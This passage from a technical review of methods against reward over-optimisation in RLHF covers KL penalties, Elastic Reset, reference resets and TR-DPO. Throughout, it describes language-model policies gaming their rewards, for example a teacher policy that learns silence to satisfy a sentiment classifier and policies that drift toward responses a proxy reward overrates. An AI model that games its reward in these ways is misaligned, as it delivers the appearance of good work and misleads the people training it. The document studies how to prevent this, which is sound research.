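At the standard setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, the methods perform about equally well. The new method loses much less quality when β is badly chosen or training runs too long, though it still lost 8 points over four passes. Part of this advantage arises because the methods were compared at equal β, where the combined penalty is stronger and keeps the policy closer to the reference model. With each method at its best setting, the result was 56.5% against 55.8%, which is no clear gain in peak quality.

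A sequel to Laidlaw and colleagues' work tries to remove the reliance on one particular proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every possible true reward that has correlation r with the proxy and train the policy for the worst of them. With both rewards in standard deviations from the reference model's average, this amounts to maximising

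r × (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

Raising the proxy by a given amount requires a certain minimum of χ² divergence, and the formula penalises only the excess over that minimum.

Liu and colleagues trained a language model against a 70-million-parameter proxy, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. Compared with the earlier χ² method, their method raised the worst-case reward from −1.84 to −0.10 but lowered the true reward from 8.30 to 5.38. The reference model scores zero on this scale, so the new method gave up about a third of the real gain to protect against rewards that did not apply. It also had an advantage on the worst-case measure because it trains on that quantity. Liu and colleagues chose r without looking at the true reward, as a developer would have to, but r remains an assumption that the user must supply without a principled way to find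 it.

### A reference model that only imitates

All these penalties measure distance from a reference model, so they are only as safe as that model. The reference model has usually learned by imitating people, so it gives some probability to things those people would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to the imitator therefore does not imply staying close to the people. If people never take a certain action and the imitator takes it 1% of the time, the KL divergence of the people's behaviour from the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because the policy sometimes takes an action they never take.

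Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that assigns weight to every computable explanation of its data, with more weight on simpler ones. In a situation without precedent, it gives some probability to people switching to a simple new behaviour. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the explanation that includes it must get a weight of at least about 2⁻²⁰ relative to the one without it. A policy can then adopt the behaviour while adding only about 14 nats to its total KL divergence from the imitator, however long the behaviour lasts. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

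Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real model by training a policy to play a teacher in conversation with a student. The Mixtral base model played the student and also served as the teacher's reference model. A small classifier rewarded the teacher for positive sentiment in the student's replies. An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune because it was either too strong for the policy to learn anything or too weak to matter once the policy found a high-scoring strategy. They instead built a policy that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation.

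At a KL divergence of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns, after which silence was the natural continuation. At 10 nats, the teacher went silent less reliably. GPT-3.5 chose the untrained model's conversations over the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time and over the 20-nat policy's 89%.

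A KL budget of 10 nats is enough for a policy to always show a behaviour that the reference model shows in one conversation out of 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers responds to a student with repeated silence, so the policy was probably exploiting the reference model's error in imitating teachers as well as the classifier's error. When they made the conversations longer without changing the budget, silence became no less frequent, and with a budget of 20 nats it became more frequent. The KL divergence per token fell even though the silence did not, so it is a poor measure of safety for long outputs.

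The experiment is small, with three runs at 20 nats and three usable runs at 10 nats, and its reward was far cruder than a modern reward model. It also tests only part of the theory. The theorem concerns behaviours that are simple because they maximise the reward, but silence is simple whatever the reward. The proposed remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any plausible explanation of the data. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks a person for help. If the correct explanation is among the plausible ones, a policy within a given KL distance of this cautious imitator is at least as close to the people being imitated. Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to compute such an imitator for a language model.

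## Elastic Reset: the algorithm and its experiments

A KL penalty restrains the policy at every update. *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes letting the policy drift for a while, pulling it part of the way back to its start, and then continuing training. The method draws on two older lines of work, one on agents that play games and control simulated robots, and one on language models that gradually stop writing normal language. Aaron Courville, of the Mila research institute in Montreal, co-authored work in both lines as well as the Elastic Reset paper.

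### Language drift in a translation game

Language drift is the loss of ordinary grammar and meaning that occurs when developers train a language model only to succeed at a task. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) introduced a translation game to measure it. One model translates a French sentence into English, and a second translates that English into German. The first model's reward is the log-probability that the second assigns to the correct German sentence. The reward does not depend on whether the first model's output is good English, and the correct English translations are used only for evaluation.

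Both models first learned to translate from transcripts of talks, then trained together on image captions. The researchers scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Training on the captions | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second model only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both models, task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
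| Both, plus a reward for fluent English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, plus rewards for fluency and for matching the image | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Training only the second model achieved most of the improvement in German and left the English unchanged. Training the first model as well raised the German score by about 2 more points but lowered the English score by nearly 15.

The fluency reward was the log-probability of the English sentence under a separate language model. Lee and colleagues also used a bonus for varied output, and the two together work much like a KL penalty towards that language model. The fluency reward improved both scores, so restraining drift need not reduce performance on the task. But the separate language model isn't given the French sentence, so its score can't distinguish an accurate translation from a fluent but irrelevant sentence. The researchers imagine a model that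 has to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion". With no constraint it might write "floopy globber", and with only a fluency constraint it might write that democracy is a political system. Adding the image reward, which depends on what the caption describes, recovered another 2 points on the English score.

*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three forms of drift. In structural drift, a model drops grammar that the task doesn't need, so "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?". In semantic drift, words change meaning, as when a model came to use "an old teaching" for an old man. In functional drift, the language no longer matches what the model does, for example when it agrees to one trade and carries out another. Perplexity detects structural drift well, because ungrammatical text is improbable, but it can easily miss the other two.

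### Imitation as a filter

To counter drift, Lu and colleagues borrowed from iterated learning, a theory of how human languages keep their structure. In this theory, each generation learns the language from a limited number of examples produced by the previous one. Regular patterns survive because a learner can infer them from a few examples, while arbitrary exceptions tend to disappear.

Seeded iterated learning applies this to a model that already knows a language. A copy of the model, the teacher, trains briefly on the task and then writes a set of examples. The original model, the student, learns to imitate these examples, and the next teacher starts as a copy of the student. The number of imitation steps is deliberately small, so the student picks up what is easy to learn from the teacher and misses much of the rest. Lu and colleagues hoped the student would pick up the teacher's improved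 skill at the task and miss its odd language.

They first tested seeded iterated learning in a toy game in which one network describes an object and another reconstructs it. Each object has five properties, each with five possible values, giving 3,125 objects, and a correct message uses one agreed word for each value. The networks started at about 65% on both the task and the use of the agreed words. Ordinary training raised both scores, but seeded iterated learning raised them clearly more. It also helped in the French-English-German game.

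*Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), by the same team, found that models trained this way gave human-written text a lower probability than models trained with a rival method did. The rival method mixes ordinary supervised training into the task training, but it could collapse late in the run. The team combined the two methods to reduce both problems.

### Resets in reinforcement learning

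The idea of resetting a network came from a different problem. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found that agents can overfit to their earliest experience and then fail to learn from later experience. In an extreme test, they let an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points and updated it 100,000 times on them. They then resumed ordinary training, but the agent still hadn't recovered after almost a million new data points.

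A second test showed that the fault was in the network, not its data. The researchers took an agent that was failing because it made nine updates per step and gave all its experience to a newly initialised copy, which learned quickly.

Their remedy was to reset some or all of the network's weights to random values at regular intervals, while keeping the replay buffer, the store of past experience the agent trains on. For Atari games they reset only the last layer, every 20,000 steps, and the average score over the middle half of the results rose from 0.380 to 0.478. For simulated robots they reset one algorithm's entire network every 200,000 steps, and the same average rose from 501 to 656. Performance dropped at each reset but usually recovered within a few thousand steps. Nikishin and colleagues attribute the quick recovery to the replay buffer, because emptying it at each reset seriously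 hurt performance.

This recipe doesn't transfer directly to language models. Resetting to random weights would erase everything the model learned in pretraining, so the natural target for a reset is the initial model. RLHF also usually has no replay buffer, since PPO and GRPO discard each batch of responses after a few updates. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that complete resets without a buffer risk catastrophic forgetting, though rare ones may be workable. It contrasts them with soft resets, which blend the current weights with fresh ones and so keep some of what the network learned. Elastic Reset is close to a soft reset, with the initial model in place of the fresh weights.

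The reason for resetting is also different. Nikishin and colleagues used resets to restore agents' ability to learn, whereas a language model that exploits its reward has learned to maximise it too well. Success with Atari games is therefore weak evidence that resets reduce over-optimisation.

### The algorithm

Elastic Reset can be added to PPO or another reinforcement learning algorithm, with or without a KL penalty. In the notation below, θ stands for the policy's weights, θ_avg for their moving average and θ₀ for the initial model:

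1. Set both θ and θ_avg to θ₀.
2. Train the policy θ for one step in the usual way.
3. Update the average: θ_avg ← η θ_avg + (1 − η) θ, where η is the decay.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until n steps have passed since the last reset.
5. Set θ to θ_avg, and then set θ_avg to θ₀.
6. Leave the value function as it is and return to step 2.

The order in step 5 matters because the policy must be set to the average before the average is reset to the initial model. Together, the average and the value function serve the purpose of the replay buffer. The average preserves part of the policy's progress, and the value function keeps what it learned about which partial responses lead to high rewards. Its predictions will be slightly off after a reset because it learned them from a policy that had drifted further, but using them is better than starting from scratch.

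Elastic Reset adds little overhead. It needs memory for one extra set of weights and a simple averaging step, while a KL penalty requires running the reference model on every response. Elastic Reset also doesn't change the reward that the policy is trained to maximise between resets.

### How far a reset pulls the policy back

After n updates of the average, the weight remaining on the initial model is ηⁿ. In the largest of the Elastic Reset experiments, η was 0.995 and the resets came 260 epochs apart. If the code updates the average once per epoch, the weight on the initial model at a reset is

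0.995²⁶⁰ = 0.27

and the other 73% is spread over the policies since the last reset, with the most weight on recent ones. But an epoch of PPO contains many gradient updates. If the code updates the average after each of them and there are 20,000 between resets, the weight on the initial model is about 10⁻⁴⁴, which is nothing.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the policy moves away from the initial model in a straight line, by one unit per update of the average. After n updates it has moved n units, and the average has moved

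n − η(1 − ηⁿ)/(1 − η)

If the first reset comes after 260 updates, the policy has moved 260 units and the average 115, so the reset cancels 56% of the policy's movement. If it comes after 20,000 updates, the average is 199 units behind the policy, and the reset cancels 1%. Noukhovitch and colleagues report that the policy recovers quickly after its resets. If each reset had cancelled only 1% of the movement, the policy would have had little to recover from, so the average was probably slow enough for the resets to matter.

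The same model shows what the two halves of step 5 contribute. These are the policy's distances from the initial model after each cycle of 260 updates, measured just after any reset:

| Cycle | No resets | Policy set to the average, average never reset | Elastic Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 260 | 115 | 115 |
| 2 | 520 | 230 | 199 |
| 3 | 780 | 345 | 260 |
| Many | no limit | no limit | 424 |

Setting the policy to the average slows the drift, but this step alone still lets the policy move 115 units further in every cycle. Returning the average to the initial model limits the total distance. Each new average starts from θ₀, so every reset pulls the policy back towards θ₀, and the pull grows with the distance already covered, as it does in an elastic band.

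### Why a reset might help, and why it might not

A reset moves the policy away from an exploit but leaves the reward model's error in place, so the next cycle can lead back to the exploit. The three-response example used for the KL penalty, in which the initial model produces the exploit once in 10,000 times, illustrates this. Suppose training follows the same idealised rule as before, but with smaller steps of exp(0.01 × proxy reward), and the moving average applies to the log probabilities. The policy then moves in a straight line, as in the table above.

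After 260 updates, the policy produces the exploit 70% of the time. The first reset cuts this to 1.6% and raises the good response to 52%. The true reward is then 0.95, close to the best achieved with any KL penalty in this example. The second cycle starts from a policy that has already covered 115 units. By the end of that cycle, the exploit makes up 99% of responses. The second reset reduces this only to 25%, and the remaining exploits cancel nearly all the gain in true reward.

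Every policy in this calculation lies on the same path from the initial model to the exploit. A reset only moves the policy back along this path, so it can't find a better policy than early stopping would. In this idealised case, the benefit of Elastic Reset depends entirely on when training ends.

Real training also involves random movement that has no effect on the reward, and averaging has an advantage here because it cancels part of that movement. Suppose each update adds an independent random shift of size 1 to the steady movement. A policy stopped after 115 updates has made 115 units of progress and accumulated random drift with a variance of 115. The average after 260 updates has made the same progress, but its random drift has a variance of only 62. For small movements, KL divergence is proportional to squared distance, so the average's random drift adds about 46% less divergence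 for the same gain in reward.

If this is what happens in practice, Elastic Reset should give a higher proxy reward at any given distance from the initial model and do less damage to abilities that the reward doesn't measure. It would not necessarily improve the quality that the reward was supposed to measure.

### The reward-drift frontier

Comparing two methods by their final rewards can be misleading, because one may simply have drifted further. Noukhovitch and colleagues argue that researchers should instead compare the reward each method gets for a given amount of drift. They plot the reward of each checkpoint, a copy of the policy saved during training, against its drift. The reward-drift frontier joins the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beats on both measures.

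Suppose method A has a reward of 2 at a KL divergence of 5 nats, 3 at 10 nats and 4 at 30 nats, where its run ends. Method B has a reward of 2.5 at 5 nats and ends its run with 3.5 at 10 nats. A has the higher final reward, but B has the higher reward at every KL divergence both methods reached. A developer who can tolerate only 10 nats should therefore choose B.

*Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) uses the same kind of plot to compare methods by their reward-model score at each KL divergence, and reports higher scores at lower divergence than PPO. However, its resets start the policy's generation partway through a human-written answer instead of from the prompt, and don't involve the policy's weights.

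How much a frontier shows about a method depends on what its two axes measure. If the vertical axis is the proxy reward, a method can have an excellent frontier and still produce a model that gives worse answers, because exploiting the reward model with little measured drift also improves the frontier. On the horizontal axis, perplexity, KL divergence and scores on other tasks respond to different kinds of drift, so the ranking of two methods can change with the measure.

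### Translation through English

The first of the three experiments on Elastic Reset used the French-English-German game. Noukhovitch and colleagues had stronger translation models than Lee and colleagues did, so the scores in the two papers are not comparable. They applied Elastic Reset to REINFORCE and compared it with a KL penalty, seeded iterated learning and the method that mixes in supervised training. The task score is the BLEU of the final German, and the drift score is the BLEU of the English in the middle, so a higher drift score means less drift:

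| Method | Task score (German) | Drift score (English) |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset scored 0.3 points lower in German but 5.5 points higher in English, a large difference. This is the most convincing of the three results because the drift score compares the English with correct translations, so the policy has no learned scoring model to exploit.

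The KL penalty was at a disadvantage, though, because its reference model was a separate English language model, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment, rather than the initial French-English translator. That model can detect bad English but not a wrong translation. In RLHF the reference model receives the same prompt as the policy, so the penalty also discourages fluent text unrelated to the prompt. A penalty towards the initial translator might have preserved much more of the English.

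The game also differs from RLHF in what goes wrong. The German translations improved, so the reward was measuring its target fairly well, but an ability that the reward didn't measure got worse. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Elastic Reset limits drift, but it doesn't test what happens when a learned reward model overrates bad answers.

### Positive film reviews, and the ablations

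In the second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 to continue the beginning of an IMDB film review as positively as possible. A small classifier trained to recognise positive reviews supplied the reward. The researchers measured drift by the policy's perplexity on real reviews, which rises as the policy assigns them lower probability. They compared Elastic Reset, applied to PPO, with ordinary PPO and with NLPO, a variant of PPO that restricts the policy to its more probable tokens.

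Elastic Reset had the best trade-off between reward and drift. Each reset reduced both, but the policy then regained reward faster than it drifted again. This would be expected if part of the drift is random movement that the policy doesn't need in order to score well.

In the main comparison, Elastic Reset used a much weaker KL penalty than the PPO baseline, because the resets were expected to deal with the extra drift. A weaker penalty lets the policy gain reward faster, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the resets from the effect of the weaker penalty.

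To help separate them, Noukhovitch and colleagues ran an ablation that varied the strength of the KL penalty in both methods. A stronger penalty gave PPO a better frontier but slowed its training, so some of its disadvantage in the main comparison may come from the fixed length of the runs. Elastic Reset was less sensitive, with similar frontiers over a wide range of strengths. With no penalty, it roughly matched PPO's best result with one, and it did best when it combined resets with a weak penalty.

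That is better evidence than the main comparison. It suggests that, in a small task with a simple reward, resets can replace much of the KL penalty's effect on drift while using less compute.

The researchers also tested variants of the two resets. One variant reset the policy to its average but never reset the average to the initial model. Another dispensed with the average and reset the policy directly to the initial model. Both did reasonably well. Resetting only to the average worked better at low rewards, because the policy kept more of its progress, while resetting to the initial model worked better at high rewards, because it removed more of the drift. Elastic Reset, a compromise between the two, outperformed both.

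It is a little surprising that the simplest variant performs well. Resetting the policy to the initial model erases all its progress, so only the value function carries over from earlier training. A better value function makes updates less noisy, which may let the policy reach the same reward by a more direct route. Some of Elastic Reset's benefit may therefore come from the value function and not from the average. GRPO has no value function, so the many current training recipes that use it would lose that part of the benefit.

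Changing the decay η made little difference, and changing the reset frequency left the frontier almost the same. This robustness is useful to developers because tuning two more settings on a large model would take too much compute. However, the reset frequency still affects where on the frontier the policy is when training stops.

### A 7-billion-parameter chatbot and the alignment tax

The third experiment is the closest to ordinary RLHF. It follows StackLLaMA, a public recipe that trains the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to answer technical questions from Stack Exchange. The reward model learned to predict which of two answers received more upvotes. Noukhovitch and colleagues then trained the policy using PPO with a KL penalty, once with Elastic Reset and once without. They report that Elastic Reset reached a higher reward with less drift.

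They also tested whether the training had damaged the model's ability to program. Losing existing abilities through training on human preferences is called the alignment tax, and InstructGPT's lower scores on reading comprehension and translation, described earlier, are a well-known example. The test was HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, scored by pass@1, the percentage of problems a model solves in a single attempt. The model trained with Elastic Reset scored 11.0 and the one trained with PPO alone scored 7.8.

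That is a relative gain of 41%, but it amounts to about five problems out of 164. If we treat the problems as a random sample and the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3.2 percentage points, the same size as the difference itself. Comparing the models problem by problem would be more precise, because both attempted the same problems, but neither method accounts for variation between training runs, which can be considerable for models of this kind. The HumanEval result is consistent with a lower alignment tax, but it would be weak evidence without the similar results on translation and IMDB.

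The trade-off remains a problem for newer methods. *Selective Generalization* compares several ways to improve a model's capabilities without losing its alignment, and finds a consistent trade-off between the two. Adding alignment examples to the training data didn't prevent misalignment, and a simple KL penalty computed on those examples beat more sophisticated methods. The experiments didn't use RLHF or test Elastic Reset, so they don't show whether a KL penalty works better than Elastic Reset.

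### What the three experiments did not measure

None of the experiments used a gold reward model or human judges to check whether the policy's answers were better. On IMDB, the same classifier supplied both the reward and the score. In the StackLLaMA experiment, the researchers added copies of the reward model trained from different random seeds. This guards against errors that vary between training runs, but not against errors that come from the preference data, because every copy learned from the same upvotes. For example, if people upvote long answers whether or not they are correct, all the copies will probably overrate length.

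This gap is serious because the KL penalty in Gao and colleagues' experiment improved the reward-drift frontier without improving the gold reward. The evidence for Elastic Reset on IMDB and StackLLaMA consists of reward-drift frontiers, so it can't rule out the same outcome.

The frontier is still useful to a developer who wants to reach a certain proxy reward with less damage to the model's grammar or programming ability. But the experiments support only the claim that Elastic Reset reduces this damage, not that it prevents over-optimisation.

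The resets are also hard to time. Noukhovitch and colleagues chose the timing by eye from the training curves, and they offer no rule for choosing it in a new task. A developer can see the proxy reward and the drift but not the peak in true reward, so a developer who waits for the proxy reward to level off may wait too long. The first reset can then undo the harm, but the next cycle brings it back, as the three-response example shows. The ablation on reset frequency doesn't resolve this problem because its frontier also used the proxy reward.

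A suitable test would repeat the gold-model design with Elastic Reset, a tuned KL penalty and the best checkpoint from an unpenalised run, then compare their gold rewards at the same KL divergence. A higher gold reward for Elastic Reset would show that it does more than stop training early. The test would take little compute by current standards.

### Later work

Nobody appears to have published that test or an independent replication of Elastic Reset, and no published training recipe for a major model appears to use it. Ackermann and colleagues, whose second author is Michael Noukhovitch, had the best opportunity to test it. They describe Elastic Reset among related methods and follow it in resetting at fixed intervals, and they had a gold model for their summarisation task. But the resets they tested move the reference model forward to the policy, and they did not include Elastic Reset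 in their comparisons.

A broader comparison, *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), also left out Elastic Reset. The paper tested eight remedies on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, all of which reshape the reward or change the reward model, whereas Elastic Reset changes the policy's weights. With plain PPO, the proxy reward kept rising while the win rate against the initial model fell. Five of the remedies, including clipping the reward, failed to prevent this, and the other three helped to varying degrees. These results don't show how Elastic Reset would have ranked.

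Later work has used Elastic Reset's two ingredients, the moving average and the reset, separately. Zhang and Ba, in *EMA Policy Gradient*, use a moving average of the policy as the reference model for a KL penalty, so the average restrains the policy but doesn't replace it. In reinforcement learning outside language models, researchers have made resets more selective. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) studies methods that score how much each network unit contributes to learning, smooth the scores with a moving average, and reinitialise only the low-scoring units. These methods are meant to keep a network able to learn as its task changes, as Nikishin and colleagues also intended, rather than to keep it close to a starting point.

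## Reference resets: moving the anchor of the KL penalty

With a fixed reference model, a KL penalty eventually stops the policy from moving further away, because the added penalty cancels any further gain in reward. Reference resets remove this limit. The developer periodically copies the current policy into the reference model, and the penalty then measures distance from there. In one set of experiments with learned reward models, resets usually raised the true reward well above what a fixed reference achieved, while in another they made little difference. The improvement in the first set is surprising because resets let a policy that is heading towards an exploit carry on, which in theory makes them look like a poor defence against over-optimisation.

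### The procedure

1. Set both the policy and the reference model to the initial model.
2. Train the policy in the usual way, with a KL penalty that measures its distance from the reference model.
3. After R steps, copy the policy's weights into the reference model.
4. Return to step 2 with the same β.

Some developers also reinitialise the optimiser in step 3. Some reset when training stalls or the KL divergence gets too large, rather than after a fixed number of steps.

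A reference reset doesn't change the policy or its proxy reward, but it drops the measured KL divergence, and therefore the penalty, to zero. The penalty slows the policy's drift within each round but doesn't limit the total, so after enough rounds the policy can be any distance from the initial model. Elastic Reset does limit the total drift, because it changes the policy itself and keeps pulling it towards the initial model.

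Resets are common. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* lists DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-R1 among the projects that periodically reset the reference model. It also treats Kimi K2's short-range penalty as a form of reset in which the reference model moves every round.

### What exact optimisation implies

Suppose that each round reaches the exact optimum for its penalty. Starting from the initial model π₀, the first round ends at

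π₁(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z₁

The second round does the same thing with π₁ as its reference model:

π₂(y) = π₁(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z₂ = π₀(y) exp(2r(y)/β) / (Z₁Z₂)

Each round adds another r/β to the exponent. After i rounds the policy is proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/(β/i)), which is what a single round from the initial model would produce with a penalty of β/i. Ten rounds with a penalty of 1 therefore produce the same policy as one round with a penalty of 0.1.

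In the three-response example, where the initial model produces an exploit once in 10,000 times, rounds with β = 1 give:

| Rounds | Equivalent β | Exploit | True reward | KL from the current reference | KL from the initial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9% | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 25.7% | −0.01 | 0.92 | 2.98 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 88.8% | −4.22 | 0.90 | 8.07 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 99.4% | −4.96 | 0.09 | 9.13 |

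A single reset lowers the true reward from 0.85 to −0.01. The KL divergence in the penalty does not reveal this drop. In the fourth round it is only 0.09 nats, because the reference model already produces the exploit 89% of the time. A developer who uses resets should keep a copy of the initial model and also measure drift from it.

The penalty can also make an exploit harder to remove. If the developer noticed the problem after the second round, reset the reference model again and corrected the reward, returning to the initial model's behaviour would now count as 1.7 nats of divergence.

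*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* proves that, with exact rounds, the policy's average reward after i rounds is within (β log C)/i of the highest possible, where C is the average number of responses the initial model needs to produce a best-scoring one. This reward is whichever one training uses. In the example, the exploit is the best-scoring response, so the theorem guarantees that resets will lead to it.

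The equivalence goes further than the final optimum. In the second round, the policy maximises the average of r − β log(π/π₁). Substituting the formula for π₁ turns this into

2 × [r − (β/2) log(π/π₀)] − β log Z₁

The bracket is the objective for a fixed reference model with half the penalty. The factor of 2 and the constant don't change the direction of the gradient. So if the first round ended exactly at its optimum, the second round's updates would point in the same direction as if the developer had kept the old reference model and halved β. Real rounds stop short of the optimum or end up somewhere else, and any benefit from resets must come from that difference, which depends on how training proceeds.

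### TR-DPO: resets without a reward model

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, applied resets to DPO, IPO and KTO, three related methods that learn directly from preference data. They call the DPO version TR-DPO, for "trust region". Their hard update copies the policy into the reference model every τ steps, while their soft update blends a fraction of the policy's weights into the reference model at every step.

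In DPO, a reset changes how hard training pushes on each pair of responses. The size of the push is proportional to σ(−m), where the margin m is

m = β [log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))]

At the start, m is 0 and the factor is 0.5. When m reaches 3, the factor is 0.05, so the pair has almost no further influence. A reset makes the policy and the reference model identical, which returns m to 0 and gives the pair about ten times the influence it had just before.

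Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that pushing again on pairs the policy has already learned reduces over-optimisation because of how DPO behaves. Training often lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response, which moves probability onto responses that nobody has judged. The loss also becomes flatter as the margins grow, which they suspect makes this movement hard to reverse, and a reset restores the curvature.

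One test of the idea used a tiny network that had to learn from a single comparison between two sequences. Across 100 runs, ordinary DPO moved some probability onto sequences outside the comparison. Either kind of reference update made those sequences less likely and the chosen one more likely. The results were similar for IPO, but KTO showed no over-optimisation in this problem even without resets.

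On real tasks, the largest gains came from Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged their answers on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, with a correction for its preference for long answers. The table gives win rates with a fixed reference model and with a hard update every 32 steps:

| Method | Base model, fixed | Base model, resets | Instruct model, fixed | Instruct model, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
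| DPO | 18.2% | 27.7% | 40.3% | 42.8% |
| IPO | 14.4% | 28.1% | 35.6% | 42.6% |
| KTO | 14.2% | 16.5% | 33.1% | 41.3% |

Gorbatovski and colleagues took the fixed-reference figures from an earlier paper whose set-up they copied, so small differences in training could account for part of the gap. They also compared reset intervals on this same benchmark, but for DPO, all five intervals they tried between 16 and 256 steps beat the fixed reference, so that result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of interval. The gains were smaller on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, and DPO on the instruct model showed no gain there.

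They also trained Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared each model with its fixed-reference counterpart on 500 prompts. With a reset every 512 steps, the model won more often than it lost in 15 of 18 comparisons. But the dataset and batch sizes imply that each summarisation run lasted about 570 steps, so its only reset came about 60 steps before the end, when the learning rate had fallen to roughly an eighth of its peak. A change that late seems too small to explain a result such as 52.5% wins to 38.2% losses, and some of the margin may be ordinary variation between runs.

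The dialogue runs provide the best evidence about over-optimisation, because Gorbatovski and colleagues varied β and plotted quality against KL divergence from the initial model. GPT-4 scored the answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence, helpfulness and harmlessness. At low divergence, resets made no difference. At higher divergence, the fixed-reference models got worse, while the models with resets reached a higher peak and stayed good over a wider range of divergence. Lowering β with a fixed reference did not match this. Unlike the reward-drift frontiers for Elastic Reset on film reviews and technical questions, this comparison doesn't measure quality with the training signal.

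### Long training with checkable rewards

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* used resets for a different purpose, to keep a 1.5-billion-parameter model improving over about 16,000 GPU hours of training on maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. The rewards came from programs or known answers. The team added resets because the KL penalty could come to dominate the loss, even with a β of only 0.0001.

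The K3 estimator may be part of the reason. If the policy samples a token that it now considers 10,000 times less likely than the reference model does, K3 is about 9,990. Multiplied by 0.0001, that is still about 1, the same size as the reward for a correct maths answer. Such tokens are rare, and averaging over all tokens dilutes their effect, but they could contribute to the sudden spikes in KL divergence the team observed.

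When scores on held-out problems stalled or fell, the team did what they call a hard reset: they reset the reference model and reinitialised the optimiser. Training went through eight runs. The score on programming problems dropped sharply when they extended the first run without a reset, but scores kept improving when they did a hard reset and kept the same settings. By the end, the model's average score had risen by 14.7% on maths, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

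Those totals are weak evidence about the effect of resets, because in later runs the team also added instruction-following data, penalised answers that never ended, doubled the number of responses per prompt and later doubled the context window. The step from the first run to the second is closest to a controlled test, but the team changed the reference model and the optimiser together. *Scaling Up RL* includes ablations of sampling temperature, clipping and ways to maintain entropy, but none that resets only the reference model.

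The evidence also has little bearing on learned reward models, because a program checked the answers, which makes moving further from the initial model much less dangerous. The resets were also timed using scores on held-out problems with reliable checks, and a developer with only a learned reward model has no such scores.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, reset the reference model whenever the KL loss exceeded 0.2, then applied a penalty with a β of 0.001. They were training Qwen3 models that reason in English to reason in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean or Thai, by gradually raising the share of reasoning steps that had to be in the target language. They used resets because changing language moves a policy far from its reference model, and the penalty was hindering the switch.

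Resetting the reference after a large divergence makes sense when the developer knows that a large change is desirable. With a learned reward model, a large divergence might also mean that the policy has found an exploit, and the reset would remove the penalty just when it was needed. The experiments can't show how much the resets contributed, because the ablation removed them together with the KL penalty.

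### Summaries judged by a gold reward model

Ackermann and colleagues tested resets against learned reward models, using the gold-model design on the familiar task of summarising Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model supplied the preferences, about 278,000 pairs, and later judged the trained policies. The researchers reset the reference model every 200 steps. These are the rates at which the gold model preferred a policy's summaries to the reference summaries in the dataset:

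| Model | Before training | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets added about 16 percentage points for the smaller model in each family and 8 for the larger Pythia. They made no difference for the larger Qwen model, which already did well with a fixed reference. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia with resets beat the 2.8-billion-parameter one with or without resets. A larger model should normally do better, so differences in tuning or chance probably affect these figures by at least a couple of points, though that is far too little to explain a gain of 16.

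TR-DPO's results ranged from 1.4 points below ordinary DPO to 1.8 points above it, so the large gains that Gorbatovski and colleagues reported did not appear on this task. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that resets help by steering the policy away from sharp peaks in the reward model's scores, and DPO has no separate reward model with such peaks.

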